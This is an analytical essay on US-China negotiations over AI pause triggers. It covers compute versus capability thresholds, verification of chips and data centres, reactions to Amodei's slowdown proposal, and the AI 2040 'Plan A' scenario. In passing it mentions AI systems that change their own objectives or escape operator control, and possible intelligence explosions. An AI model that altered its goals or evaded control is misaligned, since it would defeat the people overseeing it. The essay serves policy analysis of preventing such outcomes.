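Neither government has published a trigger it would accept, and in the autumn of 2026 officials in both countries talked as if they wanted none. Outsiders can therefore only infer each side's preference from its interests and conduct. Under individual activation, the United States should prefer a trigger on autonomous research, because China would cross that one soonest after the United States did. China should prefer a trigger on training compute, where it is much further behind. Under joint activation, the first crossing binds both countries, so they would argue less about the measure than about how early the obligations begin and how much of the American lead those obligations preserve.

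### The simple prediction

A government should favour the measure on which its own country lags, because its rival's laboratories would then reach the threshold and come under obligations before its own did. For China this points to training compute, because its largest training runs trail American ones by much longer than its models' capabilities do.

The rule does not identify a preferred metric for the United States, because American laboratories lead on all three measures. A speedup trigger that compares each country with its own past pace could be an exception, since a follower that started slowly can show the larger ratio, but no Chinese figures suggest that this has happened. American negotiators would have to choose among the measure with the shortest delay between binding the United States and binding China, a threshold low enough to preserve their current lead, and no agreement.

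The rule also assumes that the obligations are burdensome. A government that faced only a duty to report might choose its measure for other reasons.

A government may also reveal information about its own progress by proposing the metric it prefers. If China had a secret run of 10^27 FLOP, it would have no reason to propose a compute trigger at that level, so proposing one would suggest to the United States that no such run existed. A government that wants to hide how far behind it is may therefore avoid saying which metric it prefers.

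### Preferences under each activation rule

The table assumes costly obligations and an American lead on every measure.

| | Individual activation | Joint activation |
|---|---|---|
| Leader (United States) | Autonomous research, at a high level | A low line that freezes its lead, or no trigger while it expects the lead to grow |
| Follower (China) | Training compute, at a high level | A late start, or a cap that it is still well below |

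**The leader under individual activation** wants its rival to reach the threshold soon after it does. An autonomous research trigger has the shortest gap, at three to ten months, compared with about 14 months for a research speedup of 2 and 22 months for 10^27 FLOP. This trigger is also the least likely to let China overtake the United States while the United States is halted. The leader should also want a high threshold, which would postpone its own obligations without lengthening the gap.

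**The follower under individual activation** wants the longest gap. In theory its best choice is a speedup trigger set at 3, which it might never reach, but that depends on the Amdahl calculation being right. A compute trigger gives a more dependable advantage. China should prefer 10^27 FLOP to 10^26, because it would then have 27 months before any obligation instead of 10.

Under individual activation, both governments therefore want a high level but disagree about which measure to use. Under joint activation, they would disagree about the level instead, because any of the three measures can produce an early or late start depending on the level chosen. On the projections in earlier sections, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would bind both countries immediately, a 40-hour time horizon would do so in two months, 10^27 FLOP in five months, and a 170-hour time horizon in ten months.

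**The leader under joint activation** wants to keep its lead, but whether it can depends on what the trigger requires. A complete stop preserves the capability gap, while a cap on new training runs lets the follower keep training larger models until it reaches the cap. The next table starts from the largest known runs, 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 in the United States and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in China, and lets both countries keep their existing models. The last column assumes algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year.

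| Joint cap on new runs | Largest US run as a multiple of China's, once China has used its room under the cap | Time until a new run under the cap can match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 20 | 68 months |
| 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 20 | 33 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 | 18 months |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 1 | none |

A cap at or below China's largest run preserves the whole American lead in training compute. A cap between the two countries' largest runs is bad for the United States, because it stops American runs from growing and leaves China room to catch up. Even a low cap preserves the lead only temporarily, unless the agreement also restricts research into better training methods. With such methods, either country could eventually match the old American models.

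**The follower under joint activation** wants the opposite. It should ask for a cap at 5 × 10^26 FLOP or higher, so that it can catch up in training compute, or for obligations that start only after it has caught up. It also has to worry about who announces the crossing. Under a joint trigger, a forecast like the one behind Anthropic's declaration to investors in November would impose obligations on every Chinese laboratory, so Beijing would want a measure that its own inspectors could check.

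Both governments can prefer to delay a stop if each expects its relative position to improve. Suppose China is seven months behind, Washington expects the gap to grow to ten months within a year, and Beijing expects it to shrink to four. Each would rather stop next year than now, so both could refuse to stop now, even though at least one of the forecasts must be wrong.

If the United States expects its lead to grow and thinks the danger is small, its best option is no trigger. Export controls already slow China's training runs without limiting American laboratories.

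### Why states turn down deals that help them both

Political scientists have argued since the 1980s about how much a state minds when its partner gains more from an agreement. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), expressed the concern as a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

A state's utility from an agreement is V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how strongly it cares about the difference. Suppose a joint trigger is worth 10 to the United States and 14 to China, because China also narrows the American lead. If k is 1, American utility is 6 and the United States signs. If k is 3, American utility is −2 and the United States refuses, even though the agreement would leave it better off than before. A trigger that froze the American lead might instead be worth 14 to the United States and 10 to China, which would give China the reason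 to refuse.

Grieco's critics agreed that this can happen but disputed how often it does. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) showed that the problem shrinks quickly as the number of states grows, because a loss to one partner matters less when there are many others. Frontier AI is close to the two-country case, where the problem is worst. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) traced the concern to the threat of force. A partner's larger gain is dangerous if the partner can use it to attack, but much less so if war would be too destructive to consider. A lead in AI could help with cyberattacks and weapons, so on Powell's account k should be high.

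*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) nevertheless argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Grieco's formula allows for this if the shared danger is large enough. If avoiding a catastrophe adds 20 to each side's gain, the agreement is worth 30 to the United States and 34 to China. The difference is still 4, but the United States now refuses only if k is above 7.5, up from 2.5. A government's response to a proposed trigger therefore depends on both how much danger it sees and how much it fears its rival.

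### What inspectors would expose

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer another explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see can also help its rival gain a military advantage. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement, even when both would save a great deal by disarming. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the great powers' rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War.

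Verification gives each government a reason to dislike the trigger that would otherwise suit it best. China gains the most time from a compute trigger, but inspectors would have to learn where its chips are, including the smuggled ones. The United States gains most from a trigger on autonomous research, but a convincing test might expose its best unreleased models to Chinese experts.

Each government would find it easier to allow inspections under the metric the other prefers. Satellites can already see the largest American data centres, and American companies bought their chips legally, so a chip count would reveal less about the United States than about China. Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so a capability test would reveal less about them than about American developers.

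If crossing the line means stopping research, the gap matters more than exposure, and each government would probably have the preferences in the table. If it means only reporting, exposure matters more, so the United States might prefer a compute trigger and China a capability test.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued before the September talks that an agreement needs mutual self-interest but not mutual trust. That is reasonable, but Coe and Vaynman's problem can block an agreement even when both states want it.

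### Slowing down while holding on to the chips

The proposal that drew the clearest reactions came from a company, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 12, 2026), which called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Under its plan, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company, companies in democratic countries would coordinate with their governments' support, and those governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and that a coordinated slowdown could provide that time without sacrificing the American lead.

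In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) quotes his warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". In November he again argued for coordinating with China while "holding the line on export controls", and rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

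This is close to what the table predicts under joint activation, where the leading country wants everyone to slow down but also wants to keep its advantage. Anthropic has elsewhere called compute the most important ingredient of frontier models and said that democracies hold a substantial lead in it. A slowdown that left the chip controls in place would protect that lead. However, Amodei does not speak for the American government and has not proposed a trigger for the two countries.

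American officials rejected even this much restraint. On September 15, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted laboratories to answer for what they build but also thought it important to stay ahead of China.

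Two weeks later, company leaders met at the White House for a voluntary accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) then reported that Trump rejected calls for cooperation days after he and Xi agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

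The American argument depends on China being able to exploit a slowdown. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks its proponents misjudge China's capabilities. The title refers to the American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, when it had far fewer. If Vagle is right, the United States could accept a longer binding gap than its officials suppose. Even so, a leader that halted would probably lose its advantage in six to 12 months, so the argument's strength depends on whether the agreement requires a slowdown or a complete halt.

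### How China answered

On September 14, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to the slowdown calls by saying that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). In the more specific Chinese wording, reported in CCTV's *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程* (2026), Guo criticised the spread of "threat narratives" when asked about American companies that described Chinese AI as a threat. He may therefore have been objecting to claims that China is dangerous rather than to claims that AI is.

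The commerce ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. According to Stan, the state-owned Global Times supported this claim with interviews. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei asks for restrictions to hold China back while admitting that a slowdown would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

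Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, gave Qi a blunter version of this section's theory: a leader that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. Ma also predicted that no company would really slow down. Anthropic has since delayed its next training run, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says his company has also slowed internal development. These delays are short, but they count against the view that the warnings were only a tactic.

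Beijing reacted more strongly to an actual limit on compute. After Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to chips abroad in November, the foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both statements concern a rule that the United States imposed on China, so they do not show that China would reject a compute limit that applied to both countries.

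The closest thing to a Chinese preference for one metric comes from Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, he said that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he would restrict only systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives. That is a capability trigger, whereas the simple prediction is that China would ask for a compute trigger because it would take longest to reach one.

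Gao's line, at which an AI system alters its own objectives, may still suit China as a trigger. A system could do years of research without altering its objectives, so obligations might begin much later than under a trigger on autonomous research. A capability trigger would also not require counting Chinese chips. But Gao was responding to calls for a slowdown and may not have been thinking of an international trigger.

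Other speakers in Hong Kong took somewhat different views. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, with strict safety requirements like those in civil aviation. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. That is a problem for Gao's line in particular, because regulators might learn only afterwards that a system had crossed it.

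### A deal that leaves China in second place

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to slow down if the agreement keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling" and use the threat to get a deal that slows both countries. Computing power is the obvious thing to throttle, since the United States already restricts it.

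To see how such a threat could work, suppose China is seven months behind the United States and a joint agreement would keep it there. Suppose also that China values the extra safety as much as two months of lead, and the United States values it as much as three. China gains from signing if it expects to be at least five months behind without an agreement. The United States gains if it expects China to be at most ten months behind without one.

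If Beijing expects to close the gap to three months, it refuses the agreement. It accepts if the United States credibly threatens throttling that would leave China eight months behind. But if Washington believes that throttling would leave China 12 months behind, the United States no longer gains from the agreement.

For the chip controls to serve as leverage, the United States must also be willing to lift some of them in exchange for concessions. China has no reason to make concessions if the restrictions will stay whatever it does. Amodei's plan combines coordination with chip controls, so it offers China no relief in exchange for slowing down.

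Other evidence partly supports the claim about second place. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also says China is far less likely to accept limits on its AI development than it was to accept human control of nuclear weapons. Yet China agreed to something like a freeze while behind in 1996, when it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty after 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than a thousand by the United States. Neither country has ratified the treaty. China's arsenal could still deter an attack, whereas a lag in AI might be harder to accept if the leader's advantage keeps compounding.

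Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, earlier proposed that both governments back a single laboratory that would be the best in the world. If it were the only laboratory near the trigger, neither country would be bound before the other. But the two governments would have to share the methods and models that, by Coe and Vaynman's argument, they would try to protect.

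### Other explanations

Both governments may also be refusing because they disagree with the companies about the danger, regardless of who crosses first. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi says only that the technology must develop under human control. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* cites Tal Feldman and former national security adviser Jake Sullivan, who argue similarly that many decisions about chip export controls depend on how soon one expects superintelligence.

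Experience of a crisis may also matter, and China's leaders have been through nothing comparable to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Washington and Moscow made no real progress on nuclear arms until that crisis, then signed two agreements within nine months.

A sceptical government gives up little by signing a conditional agreement, so disbelief does not fully explain a refusal. A government that refuses probably also objects to the inspections, or is less sure about the future than it claims. Offering different terms would help to distinguish these explanations. If China rejected a slowdown that kept it equally far behind but accepted one that let it catch up, its likely concern would be its relative position. If it rejected both, disbelief or fear of inspection would be more plausible.

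Public statements are also part of the bargaining. The Chinese ministries answered Amodei less than two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, when neither government had much reason to reveal what it might concede.

The United States may also have no single preference. *A Strategy of Extraction*, from Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, finds no coherent American strategy for technology competition and accuses the administration of auctioning access to the highest bidder. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing controls on chips and computing power, and expects something in between. Officials who want deals might offer China chips in exchange for a joint trigger, but those who want strict enforcement would have little reason to accept any trigger that also limited American laboratories.

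## Can a trigger be drawn so that both countries are bound at about the same time?

Yes, a trigger can be drawn this way, most simply through joint activation, where both countries are bound as soon as either one crosses the threshold. Setting a different threshold for each country can also make them bind at about the same time. Combining a compute threshold with a capability test can't do this, because American laboratories would probably reach both first. Each design gives the two governments something new to argue about, and a pause that begins on the same day for both becomes harder to police as chips accumulate.

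### The designs on one example

Suppose both countries keep working at full speed, and negotiators are considering two triggers. The first is a compute line at 10^27 FLOP, which the United States would cross in 5 months and China in 27. The second is a capability test at a time horizon of 170 hours, or a working month. The United States would pass it in 10 months, and China in 17 if it is seven months behind.

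| Rule | Binds the US after | Binds China after | Binding gap | New dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line alone | 5 months | 27 months | 22 months | What counts as training compute |
| Capability test alone | 10 months | 17 months | 7 months | Who runs the test |
| Either is enough | 5 months | 17 months | 12 months | Whether a large run is dangerous in itself |
| Both are required | 10 months | 27 months | 17 months | Whether a laboratory kept its runs small to escape |
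| Compute line falls threefold a year | 3 months | 16 months | 13 months | How fast algorithms improve |
| 10^27 FLOP for the US, 5 × 10^25 for China | 5 months | 5 months | 0 | How large each country's runs are today |
| Joint activation, either is enough | 5 months | 5 months | 0 | Who controls the date |

A trigger could require either measure or both. If either is enough, the trigger binds each country at the earlier of its two crossing times, which is month 5 for the United States (on compute) and month 17 for China (on capability). If both are required, it binds at the later time, which is month 10 for the United States and month 27 for China. The gap between the countries is therefore 12 months under the first rule and 17 under the second, compared with 22 for compute alone and 7 for capability alone. The two combined gaps always add up to the same total as the two original gaps, here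 29 months. Neither rule can produce a gap shorter than the 7 months for capability alone unless China leads on one of the measures.

The "either" rule is worse for the United States if laboratories must stop once they cross a line. American laboratories would stop in month 5, when their models had a horizon of about 70 hours. Chinese laboratories could stay under the compute line and continue to 170 hours, overtaking the American laboratories before the trigger bound China.

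Requiring both measures avoids this if the compute line is low. The United States has already passed 10^26 FLOP, and China would pass it in ten months, before reaching the capability level. Both dates would then depend on the capability test and would be seven months apart. Inspectors would use the compute line only to choose which models to test. A developer could still escape the trigger by reaching 170 hours with less than 10^26 FLOP. If the first American model at that level takes 2 × 10^27 FLOP, matching it under the line would take 16 months if efficiency improved tenfold a year, or 2.7 years if it improved threefold a year.

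A compute threshold that falls over time would have to drop 34-fold a year to shorten the compute gap between the two countries to seven months. Some estimates of algorithmic progress are that high, but most are much lower.

**Separate levels** can produce any gap the negotiators want between the dates when the two countries are bound, provided they know how large each country's runs are now. The table sets each country's level at twice its largest known run. If Chinese runs grew threefold a year instead of the expected fivefold, China would reach its level two or three months after the United States. If both levels were ten times higher, the same forecasting error would open a gap of ten months, so separate levels work best when they are close to the size of today's runs. Each government would have a reason to overstate its largest run before signing, because a bigger figure would give it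 a higher level.

China would also have to accept a threshold one-twentieth as high as the American one. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

**Joint activation** needs no such ratio, but it lets the leading country choose when the trigger takes effect. American companies could keep their runs just below 10^27 FLOP, or cross that threshold when the US government thought its lead was widest. China could do little to bring the date forward, since it would not reach either threshold for 17 months.

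A calendar date would also bind both countries on the same day, and neither could dispute whether it had arrived. But it would be unrelated to progress in AI research automation, and laboratories could rush to finish their largest runs beforehand.

### A compute band with a capability test

According to GCSP, the Strategic Foresight Group's proposal would single out only models that were trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and have shown capabilities "well beyond the prior state of the art". Regulators would review the compute range as algorithms improve. They would use it only for four extreme risks: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The last is closest to AI research automation, and GCSP calls it the most debated and the hardest to define.

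This pairing would favour China as a trigger under individual activation. If "prior state of the art" means the best model in the world, a Chinese laboratory that matches an American model seven months later has not exceeded it, so China could remain unbound until it took the lead. Negotiators could fix this by comparing every new model with the best one that existed when they signed.

The gap would then depend heavily on where in the band the line is drawn. If a 170-hour horizon is considered well beyond the state of the art, the gap is seven months with the line at 10^26 FLOP and 17 months at 10^27. The United States should therefore prefer a line at the bottom of the band, and China should prefer one at the top.

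### What a rival could check

Finke (2026) finds in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that conditions for relaxing a limit on AI are generally harder to verify when they track the danger more accurately. The same is true of conditions that would trigger a limit.

Compute is the easiest of the three measures to check. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure it and that only a few companies have much of it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says inspectors could begin at once by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Proving what the chips are doing is harder. Most of the technical methods need years of development, and a government could cheat by spreading one run over many small sites.

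Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that as the compute threshold gets lower, verification would fail first at finding chips that are already hidden. Inspectors can keep control of chips they already monitor, because as a last resort they can cut the power. They can also follow new chips from the factory, since one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors and only three make the fast memory that AI chips need. Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, but if a government actively conceals its sites, inspectors can't rule out ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

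A government could therefore plausibly hide the 13,000 H100s needed for a three-month run of 10^26 FLOP, but the 127,000 needed for 10^27 are just above the number it could plausibly hide. A trigger at the bottom of the Strategic Foresight Group's band would bind the two countries at closer dates, but one at the top could be verified much more reliably.

A capability test measures the danger more directly than a compute threshold does, but its results are harder to trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists three things examiners have to know: that they are testing the right model, that the test exposes neither side's secrets, and that it measures what it should. Some chips can already run code approved by both sides in a sealed area that neither can look into, although a determined state might break the seal. Such chips could help with the first two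 problems but not the third, because the science of testing AI is still immature.

Research speedup is also closely tied to research automation, but it is probably the hardest to check. A sealed chip could prove which experiments a laboratory ran, but not how fast its staff would have worked without AI.

Finke would rank accuracy first, national sovereignty second and verifiability third. But he assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Present evidence suggests they don't, so they are more likely to start with triggers based on things they can count.

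### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes the most fully worked-out agreement of this kind, a "Plan A" for the United States and China. Its six authors present the plan as a story running to 2040 and call it a recommendation, not a prediction. They put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, explained the plan in detail in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

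The two governments make the deal in 2029. According to an unofficial *Executive summary*, each declares its computing power, and all new training runs stop while they negotiate. Each then moves its chips into data centres the other can inspect, and chip factories supply only licensed buyers. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that investigators could trace an estimated 98.5% of existing chips. Kokotajlo expects the initial monitoring equipment to cost less than $10 billion.

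Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s, they pause once AI surpasses the best human experts in every field. They spend the rest of the decade using that AI to work out how to make stronger systems safe.

Plan A starts on a date chosen by the two leaders rather than at a measured trigger, so it binds both countries at the same time. The United States gives up more, because companies in both countries have to publish their research methods and China can catch up towards the shared ceiling. Alexander thinks this "enforced tie" would attract China. Kokotajlo considers it good in itself, because he fears what a few companies or one president might do with sole control of advanced AI systems.

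Under the ceiling, capability grows mainly because laboratories use more chips, while regulators hold back new algorithms. The ceiling is designed this way because a secret project can't copy a data centre the way it can copy an algorithm from a published paper or a stolen file.

The plan doesn't depend on finding every chip. If China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, the untraced 1.5% would be 30,000, enough for a run of more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP in three months. A secret project could therefore exist, but by the plan's calculations it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with so few chips. A much better algorithm could shorten that.

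### Objections to the plan

In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder. In the Plan A scenario, computing power rises about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would once have taken a year could take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

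The plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces, and China builds its own in Canada, within reach of American forces, so neither can keep them if the deal fails. Davidson doubts that a government would destroy the other's data centres, because it would lose its own and much of its economy too. China would have a particular reason to hesitate, because the destruction would increase the American advantage in compute from less than 2:1 to 10:1. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20%, but each also keeps chips in storage in the old proportions, 80% to 8%.

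Davidson would instead begin by halting chip production and letting algorithms improve slowly. He admits that methods would then leak to secret projects, and he isn't sure which approach is safer. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* warns that placing data centres where a rival can seize them could tempt either side to strike first during a false alarm.

The blogger 1a3orn raises a more basic objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which is that the plan explains how each country could watch and punish the other, but not how they would decide what to forbid. In the scenario's own example, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, Chinese regulators don't, and the two presidents bargain and shout until Xi gives in. Experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project had broken the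 rules, whereas early-warning radar can show that missiles are in the air. A shared capability ceiling has the same difficulty, because somebody has to declare that a model has reached it.

1a3orn also doubts that China expects to fall far enough behind to want such an intrusive deal. One of the plan's authors replied that whichever country is losing will have more reason to want one, so if China caught up, the United States might want it more. That is reasonable, but it suggests that the two governments may seldom want the deal at the same time.

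Others would trust regulators less. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader guessed that Plan A could slow algorithmic progress by at most half, and preferred dismantling the factories that make advanced chips. An author conceded that this might be as good or better. Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that the plan would work as written, but thinks that attempting it might still produce evidence that persuades leaders to shut down AI development entirely.

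### Why a joint pause runs out of time

Gan asks how long two rivals could keep a pause going if either might secretly resume. In his worked example, a planned pause of 36 months, each country values pausing together at 2.5, an open race at 1.0, and a secret advance that its rival fails to answer in time at 3.2. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts its own research and the cheat is left with the value of a race. Cheating stops paying when the chance of timely discovery, p, satisfies

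1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) = 2.5

A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, but inspectors have to detect it before the follower catches up with the leader. The faster the follower could catch up, the more monitoring each country must buy to keep the chance at 32%. Neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At Gan's assumed price, monitoring is affordable only if the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

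That time starts at 12 months and shrinks as both countries add chips. It falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, after which the burden of the necessary monitoring outweighs the agreement's benefits.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
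| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower relies less on diffusion (61% of its progress, not 81%) | 8.0 |
| The follower relies much less on diffusion (41%) | 2.5 |

Halving the price of monitoring lets the two countries tolerate a catch-up time as short as 3.4 months. The limit at month 31.8 has a different cause. By then about four months of the pause remain, and the planned restart would come before a country that cheated could catch up. Shared safety research helps because it makes pausing safer, and therefore more valuable, without making cheating more attractive.

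Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The last two rows are probably closer to China's position than the first, because China has enough chips to do much of its own research. If a race carried a much higher risk of catastrophe, the agreement could not start immediately, because the leader would be too afraid of a race to respond to a breach. Its threat to restart would become believable only after six months of safety research.

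A deal that lets China draw level is even harder to sustain. Between equals, a country that cheats moves ahead immediately, so the agreement can hold only if a small lead is not decisive. Gan finds that cooperation would be supportable for 12.4 months if a lead had to reach 12 months to be decisive, and not at all if six months were enough. Plan A's pause is meant to last about five years, between countries that are nearly level.

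Gan's example assumes that a cheat secretly uses all the computing power it would normally devote to research, but under Plan A a secret project would have only the chips that inspectors had failed to find. If those were 1.5% of the total, its research would run at about an eighth of the normal pace, by Gan's assumption that four times the compute doubles the speed. Locating the chips could therefore gain much more time than his dates suggest, unless a government openly took its data centres back.
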